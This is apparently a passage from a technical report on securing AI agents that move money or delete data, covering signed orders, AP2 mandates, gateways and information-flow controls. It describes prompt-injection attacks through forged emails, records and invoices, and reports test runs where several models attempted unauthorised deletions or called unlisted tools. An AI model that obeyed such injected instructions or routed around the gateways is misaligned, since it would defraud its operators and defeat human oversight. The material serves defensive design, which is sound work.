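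People may make standing approvals too broad. By Anthropic's figures, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how session-long and permanent approvals reduce fatigue but quietly widen what the agent may do. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to frequent requests in commercial products is often an automated reviewer that the user has little or no control over.

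People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant took 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information).

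The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the share of unwanted actions that the group with rules blocked was also 20 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. These people had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Part of that gap arises because people who chose "never" did not see those requests, which left more permissive people to answer them, but that can't explain why the group blocked less overall.

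This is evidence against assuming that fewer requests will make people more careful. It is weaker evidence against standing approvals with limits, because the rules in the study had none. "Allow spending" would have covered both the lounge pass and a new car, so people had good reason to prefer "ask". Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still requiring approval for new ones. A finance department can do this more easily than the study's participants could, because it already knows its suppliers and roughly what it pays them.

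Unlike a broad "always allow", limits also cap the possible loss, which makes the risk easy to calculate. In the example above, a thief who fully controlled the agent could send at most £200,000 a month under the standing approval, and only to real suppliers' accounts. The thief would gain nothing unless he owned one of those accounts or could change the directory.

A company that combines the formula with standing approvals ends up with three tiers.

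| What the agent needs | Payments | Deletions | Permission changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | Small payments to known accounts, within cumulative limits | Data that the company can reliably restore | Temporary suspension of ordinary accounts |
| A standing approval | Regular suppliers, up to a monthly limit | Routine clearing of named folders | None |
| A separate signature | New or changed accounts, and anything over a limit | Logs, backups and data without a tested backup | Everything else |

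Permission changes don't belong in the middle row because a single one could remove the limits on everything else. Some companies will also want a tier of actions that the agent may never take, whoever signs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking for prohibited actions first, then for actions that need no approval, and sending the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them, and warns that very fine distinctions become a burden to maintain.

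Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how much a company can leave in the lowest tier. The agent may read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because programmers can review its edits in the project's version history. An automated reviewer examines most other actions. By default it blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logs and changes to the agent's own permissions. However, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says the tool should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. An automated reviewer can reduce the number of requests that reach the director, but it can't consent for her.

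### What the guidance of 2026 recommends

Official and industry advice largely agrees on which actions need a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve any high-impact action in advance, such as a system reset, an outgoing network connection or the deletion of critical records. They would hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and forbid agents to change their own privileges. They also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. In separate advice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

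Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. A trade press article, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), gives a more concrete list: payments, the use of credentials, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Data exports and the use of credentials are the main additions to the three kinds of action considered here. A company whose customer records are worth more than its bank balance should probably put exports in the top tier too, because restoring a backup does not undo a leak.

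A person can approve an action without signing it. Clicking "yes" in a chat window is approval, but it may leave no proof of who clicked. The six agencies do ask for signatures, in a separate recommendation that organisations require "cryptographic signing for authorised commands and instructions". Taken literally, this covers every command, however trivial. That is reasonable for routine messages between machines, which software can sign with almost no effort. If a person had to sign each one, the time and fatigue would soon outweigh the benefit.

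The agencies let each organisation set the threshold, and advise it to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In the formula, impact is L, likelihood is p, and reversibility reduces L. The list omits the burden of asking. The Frontier Model Forum does raise it, warning that users may approve requests without thinking and that such approvals can create an illusion of oversight.

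The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that lets an agent pay £48,000 invoices has gone beyond that advice, even if it requires signed instructions.

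## Write an instruction that can safely be signed

Once a company has decided that the £48,000 payment needs a signature, it has to choose what the finance director will sign.

### Sign the payment, not the request

If the director signs an ordinary sentence, such as "Please pay Harlow Fittings' latest invoice to their new account," the agent will have to look up the amount and account number in emails and PDFs that a thief may have written. Her signature would verify even if those details were false.

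*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software check the origin and integrity of each input before the model reads it. That makes the director's message harder to forge, but the model still has to turn her words into a payment, which the signature doesn't cover.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs the tool call instead. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) Before a tool runs, the system writes the call as a structured record with the tool's name, the permitted scope, a policy identifier and a timestamp. It compares the record with the company's rules, signs it if it complies, and verifies the signature just before execution. If anyone has changed the record since it was signed, verification fails.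 In tests, verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed and rule-breaking records. A payment system should reject all of them, because checking whether a record has expired requires no judgement.

In this design, the software holds the signing key and signs any payment that passes its rules, so the signature shows that the payment complied with policy but not that the director ordered it. If a forged email led the agent to request a permitted payment, the software would sign that too. A company that wants proof of both compliance and the director's approval also needs a record of the exact payment, signed with the director's own key.

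### Nine fields

Here is such a record for the £48,000 payment, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Finance director | A clerk signs with his own valid key, puts her name in the covering email and gets her higher limit |
| Agent | Invoice agent | The thief also gives the order to the payroll agent, which pays it again |
| Action | One bank transfer from the main account | She signed to enter the invoice in the accounts, and the thief uses her signature to pay it |
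| Payee account | Harlow Fittings, with sort code and account number | The thief fills in his own account |
| Amount | 4,800,000 pence | £48,000 becomes £480,000 |
| Purpose | Invoice 2291, with a hash of the PDF | The supplier counts the money towards another invoice and demands payment for 2291 again |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. on 12 March | She pays by another route after a delay, and someone presents the old order in September |
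| Single-use number | A long random number | The thief presents the order ten times in a minute |
| Policy version | Payment rules, version 14 | She signed when staff still phoned every supplier with new bank details. An insider removes that step, and the old order goes straight through |

The payee field needs the account number as well as the name, because this fraud keeps the supplier's name and changes only the account. Even the full number doesn't help if she copied it from the thief's email.

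An order signed under an old policy version should still be subject to new limits. If the rules have changed since the director signed, the gateway should prompt her to sign again under the current ones.

The company also has to specify how software writes each record. One program might write the amount as 4800000 and another as 4800000.0, or put the fields in a different order. Either difference changes the digest, so a genuine order would fail the check. A canonical form, meaning a single permitted way to write each record, prevents these false refusals. Jamshidi and colleagues convert every record to canonical form before hashing it, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a standard for online shopping by agents, prescribes a published form called RFC 8785. Two programs might also read the same record differently. If a thief gets the director to sign a record with two payee fields, the gateway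 might check the first while the payment program uses the second. The gateway should therefore reject records with repeated or unknown fields.

Deletions and permission changes can use the same layout, with other details in place of the payee and amount. An order to delete a folder should list the files, or include a hash of the list. Otherwise, someone could move the customer database into the folder after the director signs. A permission change should name the account, the resource, the level of access and an end date, so a contractor's week of access doesn't become permanent.

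### The European rule on amount and payee

Bank customers in Europe already approve payments with a shorter version of this record. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which sets the EU's standards for strong customer authentication, requires the code that authorises a remote electronic payment to be specific to the amount and payee. The payer must be able to see both, any change to either must invalidate the code, and the bank may accept the code only once. This is usually called dynamic linking, a term also in AP2's glossary. The UK kept the rule when it left the EU.

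A bank can use a message authentication code instead of a digital signature, although the code is weaker evidence in a dispute.

If the director approved the £48,000 in her bank's app, this rule would stop a thief who changed the account or the amount afterwards. It doesn't require the code to cover the agent, the invoice or the company's payment rules. It is also looser for batches, where the code must match the total and the list of payees but not each payee's share. A dishonest supplier in a batch of 40 could therefore be paid more, and the others less, without invalidating the code. A company that signs batches should sign a hash of the full list, including each amount.

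Regulators can also exempt dedicated corporate payment systems that they consider equally secure, so a company whose agent pays through such a system should ask its bank whether dynamic linking applies.

### Two mandates for one purchase

The most complete design for signed orders to agents is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and updated to version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 is for agents that shop, and its central document is the mandate, a signed record of what someone has authorised an agent to buy or pay. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

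The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles.

| Role | Part in a purchase |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, fills the basket and presents the mandates |
| Merchant | Signs the final checkout and compares the mandate with it |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token is for this checkout and takes the payment |
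| Trusted surface | Shows the user what the mandates contain and obtains consent before signing |

One company can play several roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every role must do its checking in conventional code, even if it uses a model for other work.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a £900 printer and stays at her desk to approve the purchase. The agent adds it to the basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout that lists the printer and the price. The agent then drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate is for the merchant and authorises the purchase of these goods. The payment mandate is for the wallet, the card network and the processor, and authorises this payment to this merchant. The trusted surface displays both, and the manager approves them, for example with her fingerprint. The wallet checks the signed payment mandate and releases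 a token, which the merchant uses to take the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

With two mandates, the wallet and the card network don't need to know what the manager bought. But a thief might take her payment mandate for the printer and attach it to £900 of gift cards from the same shop. AP2 prevents this by putting the same hash in both mandates:

checkout hash = transaction ID = H(checkout signed by the merchant)

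The gift cards have a different checkout and therefore a different hash, so the payment mandate for the printer won't match. In a dispute, an investigator can use the same hash to link the two mandates.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows a mandate to be signed either with the user's own key or by the company that provides the agent, after that company's trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. In the second case, the merchant has to trust the provider's word that the user agreed. A company that may have to prove that its finance director ordered a payment should have her sign with her own key.

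AP2 does not yet suit the £48,000 invoice. Its first version supports payment cards, and bank transfers are still on the roadmap. The payee field holds the merchant's identifier, name and, optionally, website, but no bank account. Card payments don't need one, because the card system already records where to send a merchant's money. With an invoice, the mandate would omit the one detail that the thief wants to change. The expiry date is also optional, and the version number identifies the mandate's format, not the buyer's payment rules.

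### Buying later, within signed limits

Version 0.2 also covers purchases that the agent makes after the user has left. The user signs "open" mandates, which set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase.

In AP2's example, the user's open mandate authorises the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop, for up to $200, within the next hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199. The open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied it could not use it without the agent's private key. The closed mandate contains a hash of the open one, so nobody can pair it with more generous limits. The merchant and the wallet check the whole chain and compare the purchase with every limit that applies. They must treat a limit they don't recognise as a failed check, and they can ask for the user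 to approve the purchase directly.

An open mandate resembles a standing approval for regular suppliers. It can restrict the merchants, items, payment size, total spending, frequency and dates. One difference is that businesses outside the buyer's control check these restrictions, so the limits still apply if a thief takes over the buyer's systems.

The agent needs a signing key for this. A key within an agent's reach is normally dangerous, but this one is useful only within limits that a person has signed. AP2 also suggests that conventional code check each closed mandate before signing it, so that the model never handles the key directly.

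Limits have to be unambiguous too. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but one example in its documentation gives it as 100.50. One program could read that as $100.50 and another as about one dollar. A company that writes its own format should state the unit in the field's name and test what happens at the limit.

The signatures and limits protect a mandate only once it exists. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who manipulates what the agent reads beforehand can obtain a validly signed purchase that the user did not want.

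### Using an order only once

Version 0.1 had a more basic problem. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) found that its specification did not require anyone to stop a valid mandate from being used twice, or to check strictly, at the time of payment, that the mandate belonged to this merchant and task. They point out that a mandate can be reused without a thief, because an agent that gets no answer from a server often tries again, and several copies of an agent may work in parallel. A thief could also find valid mandates in a system's logs and present them.

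They propose a gateway between the agents and the merchant, with two checks beyond the signature and the expiry time. The first compares a hash of the current circumstances with one in the signed mandate:

context hash = SHA-256(task || agent || merchant || scope)

If someone presents the mandate to another merchant, the two hashes differ. The fields need separators or fixed lengths, because otherwise agent 1 with merchant 23 would give the same string as agent 12 with merchant 3. The second check looks up the mandate's single-use number in a list of used numbers. The gateway must look up and record the number in a single step, because otherwise two copies arriving together could both pass before either was on the list.

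| Checks in addition to signature and expiry | Same order, presented twice | Order redirected to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Context hash | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Single-use number | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

The gateway stopped every simulated attack and blocked no legitimate requests when it used both checks, and stopped no attacks when it used neither. Those results follow almost directly from the design, since a gateway that doesn't check for repeats can't find them. The finding that neither check can replace the other is more useful. Together with the signature check, they took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, most of it spent on the signature. Lan and colleagues say their gateway requires no change to the mandate format, but whoever issues the mandate still has to include the number and the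 context hash.

An expiry time can't replace the single-use number either. Jamshidi and colleagues put the chance of a successful replay at no more than ε/T, where T is how long an order stays valid and ε is the uncertainty from clocks and network delays. This limit falls as T grows because it counts only copies accepted after the order expires. It leaves out copies that arrive while the order is still valid, and a thief has more time to send those when T is longer.

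The gateway must also remember each order's number for at least as long as it would accept the order. Lan and colleagues keep each number for 60 seconds and accept orders up to 60 seconds old. They also suggest allowing for clocks that differ by five seconds. If a company did this by accepting orders up to 65 seconds old but still forgot the numbers after 60, a thief would have five seconds to reuse an order. A company that makes a few hundred payments a month can avoid the problem by keeping every number permanently. If it runs several copies of the gateway, they must share one list of numbers.

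Single use can cause false refusals when a connection fails. Suppose the gateway records the order's number and sends the £48,000 payment, but the bank's reply never arrives. If the agent tries again, the gateway will refuse, even if the bank never received the first request. The gateway can solve this by sending the number to the bank with the payment and repeating the request under the same number, provided the bank treats both requests as one payment.

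Rajagopalan and Rao use a running count instead of a list. Every request carries the current count, each completed call raises it by one, and the gateway rejects any request with a different count. This takes less storage, but if an agent prepares two payments at the same time, both will carry the same count and the second will fail.

Version 0.2 of AP2 fixed much of the problem with redirected mandates. A payment mandate must now refer to its checkout, and the merchant must compare the hash with the latest version of that checkout. The links between open mandates, closed mandates and the agent's key serve the same purpose.

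The protection against double use is weaker. In the trainers example, three separate purchases of $199 would each satisfy the signed limits. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. The wallet, the card network and the processor may reject overlapping mandates but are not required to, so the main duty falls on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The documentation assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the model, but this is probably a slip, because another passage recommends conventional code. The rule for total budgets is stricter, because whoever checks a budget must add up earlier payments. A company that adapts this design should have its own gateway refuse any second use rather than rely on the agent to prevent it.

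### Passing an order through several agents

The invoice agent might ask a second agent to check the invoice and a third to send the money. The third agent then has an instruction from another agent and needs to check whether a person with the necessary authority approved it. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user and a second identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do for the user. A bank that receives all three can tell whose agent is calling and what that person has allowed. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into auditable access rules. That step needs care,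 because a translation error would change what the agent is authorized to do.

IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft from February, would add standard fields for the agent's identity, task and limits, the chain of delegation, and the need for human oversight. It has not been adopted as a standard and was due to expire on 6 August.

Rajagopalan and Rao's authenticated prompts deal with what happens to permissions along the chain. Each instruction has a list of allowed resources, a list of denied resources and a set of constraints, such as "read only". When an agent derives a new instruction from an earlier one, the lists combine as follows:

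allowed(new) = allowed(earlier) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(company)

denied(new) = denied(earlier) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(company)

The new instruction can use only what all three sources allow and none of them denies. Where constraints differ, the strictest applies. In one of the paper's examples, the original request denies access to credentials. An agent searches for files about authentication, lists a folder and then tries to read a credentials file. The first two steps succeed, and the third fails because the denial has passed down the chain.

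Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about such chains:

1. Permissions never grow from one instruction to the next.
2. Anything denied at one step remains denied at every later step.
3. A chain can't exceed a fixed length.
4. No series of steps can reach a resource that the original request denied.

The proofs are short, because the intersection of several sets can't be larger than any one of them. The theorems protect a real company only if their assumptions hold, namely that attackers can't break the signatures and hash functions or tamper with the register of agents, and that the provider delivers the model's output unaltered. The rules must also be right. Rajagopalan and Rao call this last requirement the biggest limitation, and acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

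Delegation makes it more important for the first instruction to be exact. If the director's original request allows the agent to "pay this month's invoices", for example, a derived instruction to pay £48,000 to the thief's account may be within its permissions. The thief would then get the money even though all four theorems held. If the request allows payments only to Harlow's account, the derived instruction fails.

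The theorems also apply to only one chain at a time. Suppose an agent with a limit of £48,000 passes the task to three others, each with the same limit. None of them has more authority than the first, but together they could spend £144,000. To prevent this, the gateway has to keep a running total of spending under the original order, or the first agent has to divide its limit among the others.

The procedure that Rajagopalan and Rao publish for checking a call has another gap. It verifies the calling agent's signature and combines the permissions attached to the call with those of the tool and the company, but it does not compare the attached permissions with those of the earlier instruction. A thief who controlled an agent's software and its key might therefore attach wider permissions than the agent had received. The tool's and the company's rules would still limit him, but the director's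 might not. A company that uses this design should have the gateway work out the permissions again from the director's signed order.

### Standards for recording intent

Several industry groups are working on common formats for recording what a customer has authorised, but none had published a final standard by early October 2026. Mastercard introduced its Verifiable Intent framework in March. According to *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, the framework links the customer's identity, instructions and transaction in one tamper-resistant record. In April, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open login standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will draw on both designs to write specifications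 for payments by agents.

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is working on limits that cover several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may be valid on its own, but the fourth could take the total over $300. If the agent uses several shops, no single shop can see the total.

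In September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework that includes "Intent Services", which would let merchants, banks and card networks register a customer's instructions and check how much of a budget remains. EMVCo asked for comments by 30 September, and two days later PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described the services as a proposal. A shared register would make it harder to exceed a signed limit, but it would also hold a lot of information about what people plan to buy.

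These designs are also at an early stage of use. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they could not find a complete public deployment of AP2. EMVCo's draft covers only card payments, so a company that pays invoices by bank transfer will need its own record for now. The company should include a format version in each record, as AP2 does, and have the gateway reject versions it doesn't recognise. It can then switch to a common standard later and still know how to read its old orders.

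## Check the signature outside the model

The director's signed record protects the £48,000 only if something checks it before the money moves. If the company leaves that check to the agent's model, which already reads the order, the thief can still target the model.

### Why a model can't be the only checker

Suppose the model is told to pay only on a valid signature. The thief ends his email with a long string of letters and digits and adds that the payment system has already verified it. His email and the director's genuine order both reach the model as text. They differ only in whether the signature verifies, and finding that out requires a calculation.

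A language model is badly suited to that calculation. Hashing a 400-character record with SHA-256, a common hash function, takes 448 rounds of arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and one wrong bit makes the result wrong. Verifying the signature then takes many operations on numbers of more than 70 digits. A capable model might manage all this, but it would be slow and could still get the wrong answer. Ordinary software does it correctly in a fraction of a millisecond. If the company used a message authentication code instead, the model would also need the secret key in its context, where hidden text could lead it to reveal the key.

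If the model calls a program to do the arithmetic but then reads the result and decides whether to pay, the thief only has to influence that decision.

Companies often try to prevent this by adding warnings to the model's instructions. In one of Leong's tests, such warnings cut unauthorised deletion calls by GPT-4.1-mini from 100% to 1%. Leong then tested the strongest single defence for GPT-4.1-mini by having a second model reword the attack without seeing the warning. One of the first 50 versions succeeded every time it was tried. Claude Sonnet 5 withstood 900 attempts by a similar attacker. In later months, the successful attack no longer worked on GPT-4.1-mini either, so a company's protection can change even when the company changes nothing.

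A second model could approve each call, but it would be slow and would read much of the same text as the first. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a checker of this kind for an airline's booking agent and compared it with fixed rules in software. The model-based checker made conversations 74% longer on average, while the rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. On the airline's tasks, the checker did about as well as the rules when it used a strong model and worse than the rules when it used a smaller one.

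### What the gateway does

The alternative is for the model to propose a payment and the gateway to approve or block it. For the £48,000 payment, this could work as follows.

1. The model requests a payment of £48,000 to a particular account and names the signed order that authorises it.
2. The gateway fetches the order and verifies the signature, using the director's public key from the company's own records.
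3. It compares the request with the order. The agent, action, account and amount must match, and the director must have the authority to order that much.
4. It checks that the order has not expired.
5. It looks up the order's single-use number and marks it as used.
6. It adds the bank credential to the request and sends the payment.

If any check fails, the gateway blocks the payment and records why. It should return less detail to the model than it writes to the log, because a hijacked agent could use the full reason to improve its next attempt.

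The gateway checks for prior use last so that a thief can't use up a genuine order by presenting it with the wrong amount. Leong's prototype follows a similar sequence, checking the authentication code, the action, the scope, the expiry time and then prior use.

The model should never have access to the bank credential. If it did, a hidden instruction could get it to email the credential to the thief, who could then pay himself without going through the gateway.

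*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) describes an early version of this idea. The user's device attaches a list of current permissions to each request, and the server compares every proposed call with the list. Finding a photo needs little permission, but emailing a password might require the user to have logged in within the past five minutes. To detect tampering, the server checks that a public key attached to the list matches its own private key for those permissions. This check looks weak because public keys are not secret, so a thief could copy one from a more privileged request. Signing the whole order avoids this problem.

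Even a well-designed gateway can fail through small errors in its checks. Leong's tests turned up a record dated ten minutes in the future that passed the expiry check. The software had computed

age = current time − time on the record

and rejected anything older than 300 seconds. The future record had an age of −600 seconds, so it passed. Only someone with the signing key could have exploited this, and Leong fixed it by also rejecting records dated more than five seconds ahead.

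### No way round the gateway

All of this protects the company only if every route to the bank passes through the gateway. Agents often have more routes than their owners realise. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to install its gateway. A company can place it between the agent and its external tools without changing the agent's code, but the gateway then misses any tools built into the agent. Covering those too means adding a few lines of code to the agent. In Leong's sandbox, Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-execution tool that was not on the gate's list of privileged tools. No harm followed, because the sandbox had no such tool and returned a dummy answer. In a real system, the code might have been able to delete files directly.

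Making every such route useless would be safer than trying to find and close them all. If only the gateway holds the bank credential, and the bank accepts payments only with that credential, a forgotten tool can reach the bank's website but can't move money. Likewise, the agent can't use a forgotten tool to delete files if its own account can only read them and the gateway deletes them through a separate account.

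### Forged records and real deletions

One test in Leong's paper, revised in October 2026, put a forged record asking for a deletion into the context of four models. GPT-4.1-mini tried to make the deletion in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 tried in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never tried. The gate blocked every attempt, and would have done so however often the models tried, because none came with a valid token, a short signed permission for a particular action. When the three models that tried had a token, 97.5% to 98.2% of authorised deletions went through. The attempt rates don't predict what a newer agent would do, because all four models date from 2025 and such rates vary greatly with the wording and the system prompt.

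Leong then built a sandbox with real files to delete. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each went through nine scenarios 50 times, for 1,350 trials. Software outside the model issued the tokens and never showed them to it. When a model requested a deletion, the gate compared the path in the request with the token's scope. Leong compared the files before and after each trial, so the results did not depend on the gate's own records.

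| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | All rejected before reaching the model |
| Genuine record requests a deletion, no token | 150 | 123 attempts, all blocked |
| Genuine record requests a deletion outside the token's scope | 108 | 83 attempts blocked as out of scope |
| Genuine record requests a deletion inside the token's scope | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
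| Owner approves a deletion | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| Ordinary request, no deletion needed | 150 | At least one tool call in 146 trials |

No file outside a token's scope disappeared in any of the 1,350 trials. This is unsurprising, because software that compares two codes will reject a pair that doesn't match. The result shows that Leong's software worked as intended with requests from real models. Leong didn't test how well the design would withstand an attacker who stole a key, forged a token or sent many requests at once.

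In 34 of the 83 out-of-scope attempts, the model named a link inside the permitted folder that pointed to files outside it. A simple check of the path's text would have allowed all 34. Leong's gate blocked them because it followed each link to its destination before checking it. For payments, the gateway likewise has to check the account that will receive the money, not just the supplier's name.

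Most of the 30 failures among the approved deletions occurred because the test cut off each model's output after 500 tokens, which often stopped Claude before it made its request. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the three models made at least one approved deletion in 144 of 150 trials.

Rejecting unsigned records before the model reads them is not enough. In a separate simulation with 37 models, Leong replaced unsigned content with a notice that verification had failed. The average rate at which models requested the forbidden action fell from 45.2% to 2.5%, and no attack through a forged memory or forged tool result succeeded. But a few models still requested the action because the rest of the conversation pointed towards it. GPT-4o-mini did so every time in one scenario. A company therefore also needs to check the actions a model requests before carrying them out.

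### The confused deputy

The 31 deletions inside the token's scope are examples of the confused deputy problem, which the computer scientist Norman Hardy named in 1988. In Leong's test, a trusted tool signed a record containing an attacker's request to delete files. The signature was genuine, so the record reached the model. The software around the model held a valid token for the folder containing those files. Every check passed, and the files were deleted. With the larger output limit, this happened in 36 of 42 trials.

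Nobody had forged anything. The tool's signature showed which tool had delivered the text, and the token showed that the agent was allowed to delete files in the folder, but neither showed that the owner wanted these files deleted.

The same thing could happen to the company with the invoice agent. Suppose its scanning software signs every invoice it reads, and the agent has a standing approval to pay Harlow up to £5,000 a month. A dishonest employee at Harlow hides a request for £5,000 in an invoice when only £900 is due. The software signs the invoice, the amount is within the limit, and the gateway allows the payment.

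The standing approval at least caps the loss. An order for one payment that specifies the account and amount would give the agent no extra authority to misuse.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, try to catch a confused deputy by making the model state what it is doing and why, in fixed fields. The gateway compares these statements with the company's own records of the request, the policy and the data involved. For a payment, it would require

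amount in the call ≤ amount the model states ≤ amount the user's request allows

The gateway blocks the call if it finds a contradiction and sends the call to a person if the result is uncertain. A matching explanation never adds authority. If the person approves the call, the gateway must check the current facts again, because the policy or the request may have changed.

The gateway let through none of 96 serious contradictions, but Zhu and Wang wrote those test cases themselves. In 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, their existing controls already kept every call from running automatically, and the new check refused the calls outright. The method also needs a reliable record of what the user asked for. The director's signed order could be that record for the £48,000 payment.

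### Tracking where each value came from

Some designs protect an agent without any signatures by recording where its data came from. Fides, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from a mixture is untrusted:

trusted + untrusted → untrusted

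The user's request starts as trusted, unlike an email from a stranger. Before a consequential call, such as a payment, ordinary software checks whether untrusted data could have influenced the model's decision, and blocks the call if so.

In Fides, once the planning model reads untrusted text, its later decisions count as untrusted. Reading a single outside email would soon leave the agent unable to do anything important, so Fides hides untrusted text from the planning model and shows it only a placeholder. The planning model can pass the placeholder to a tool, ask a separate model with no tools to extract something from the text, or open the text itself.

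With these checks on, no real injection succeeded in AgentDojo, but an agent using GPT-4o completed only 52.5% of the benchmark's banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an unprotected agent. Many of those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the design is meant to prevent. Paying an invoice similarly requires an agent to act on the contents of a document.

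The company would also have to choose its policy carefully. The tested policies checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted, but not whether the values passed to it were. Under such a policy, the planning model could decide to pay Harlow's invoice without reading it, and pass along the thief's hidden account number. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy can require trusted values too. That would stop the thief, but it would also block the payment whenever a genuine supplier's new account number appeared only in the invoice.

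Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a newer version of Fides called Prudentia, which gives the model the labels and policies so it can plan around them. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia required 19.2 human decisions across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for Fides. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

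Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants and assumed that a reviewer would always decide correctly. Endorsement also covers more than a signature on a payment does. A director who endorses a whole invoice has vouched for everything in it, including the account number and any text she failed to notice.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the work more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and another reads untrusted data but has no tools. A program called an interpreter runs the plan step by step, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. A line hidden in an invoice can't add a payment to the plan, because the planning model never reads the invoice.

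CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Yu and colleagues report that it lowered the share of tasks completed by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design works with an unmodified model, but that its plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where data could flow.

Like *PROVISO*, both systems trust the user's request, so neither would stop a thief who impersonates the director. A signature can supply evidence that the order came from the director. The company could trust an order only if its signature verifies under the director's key, and use either system to prevent anything else from changing the order.

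### Limiting the calls themselves

Progent leaves the data alone and restricts the calls. Its rules name a tool and the values it may receive, for example the payment tool with Harlow's account and at most £48,000. A model drafts the rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules:

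calls allowed by new rules ⊆ calls allowed by old rules → apply automatically

Progent requires approval for any rule revision that would let the agent do more. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though all of these revisions were approved automatically. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules.

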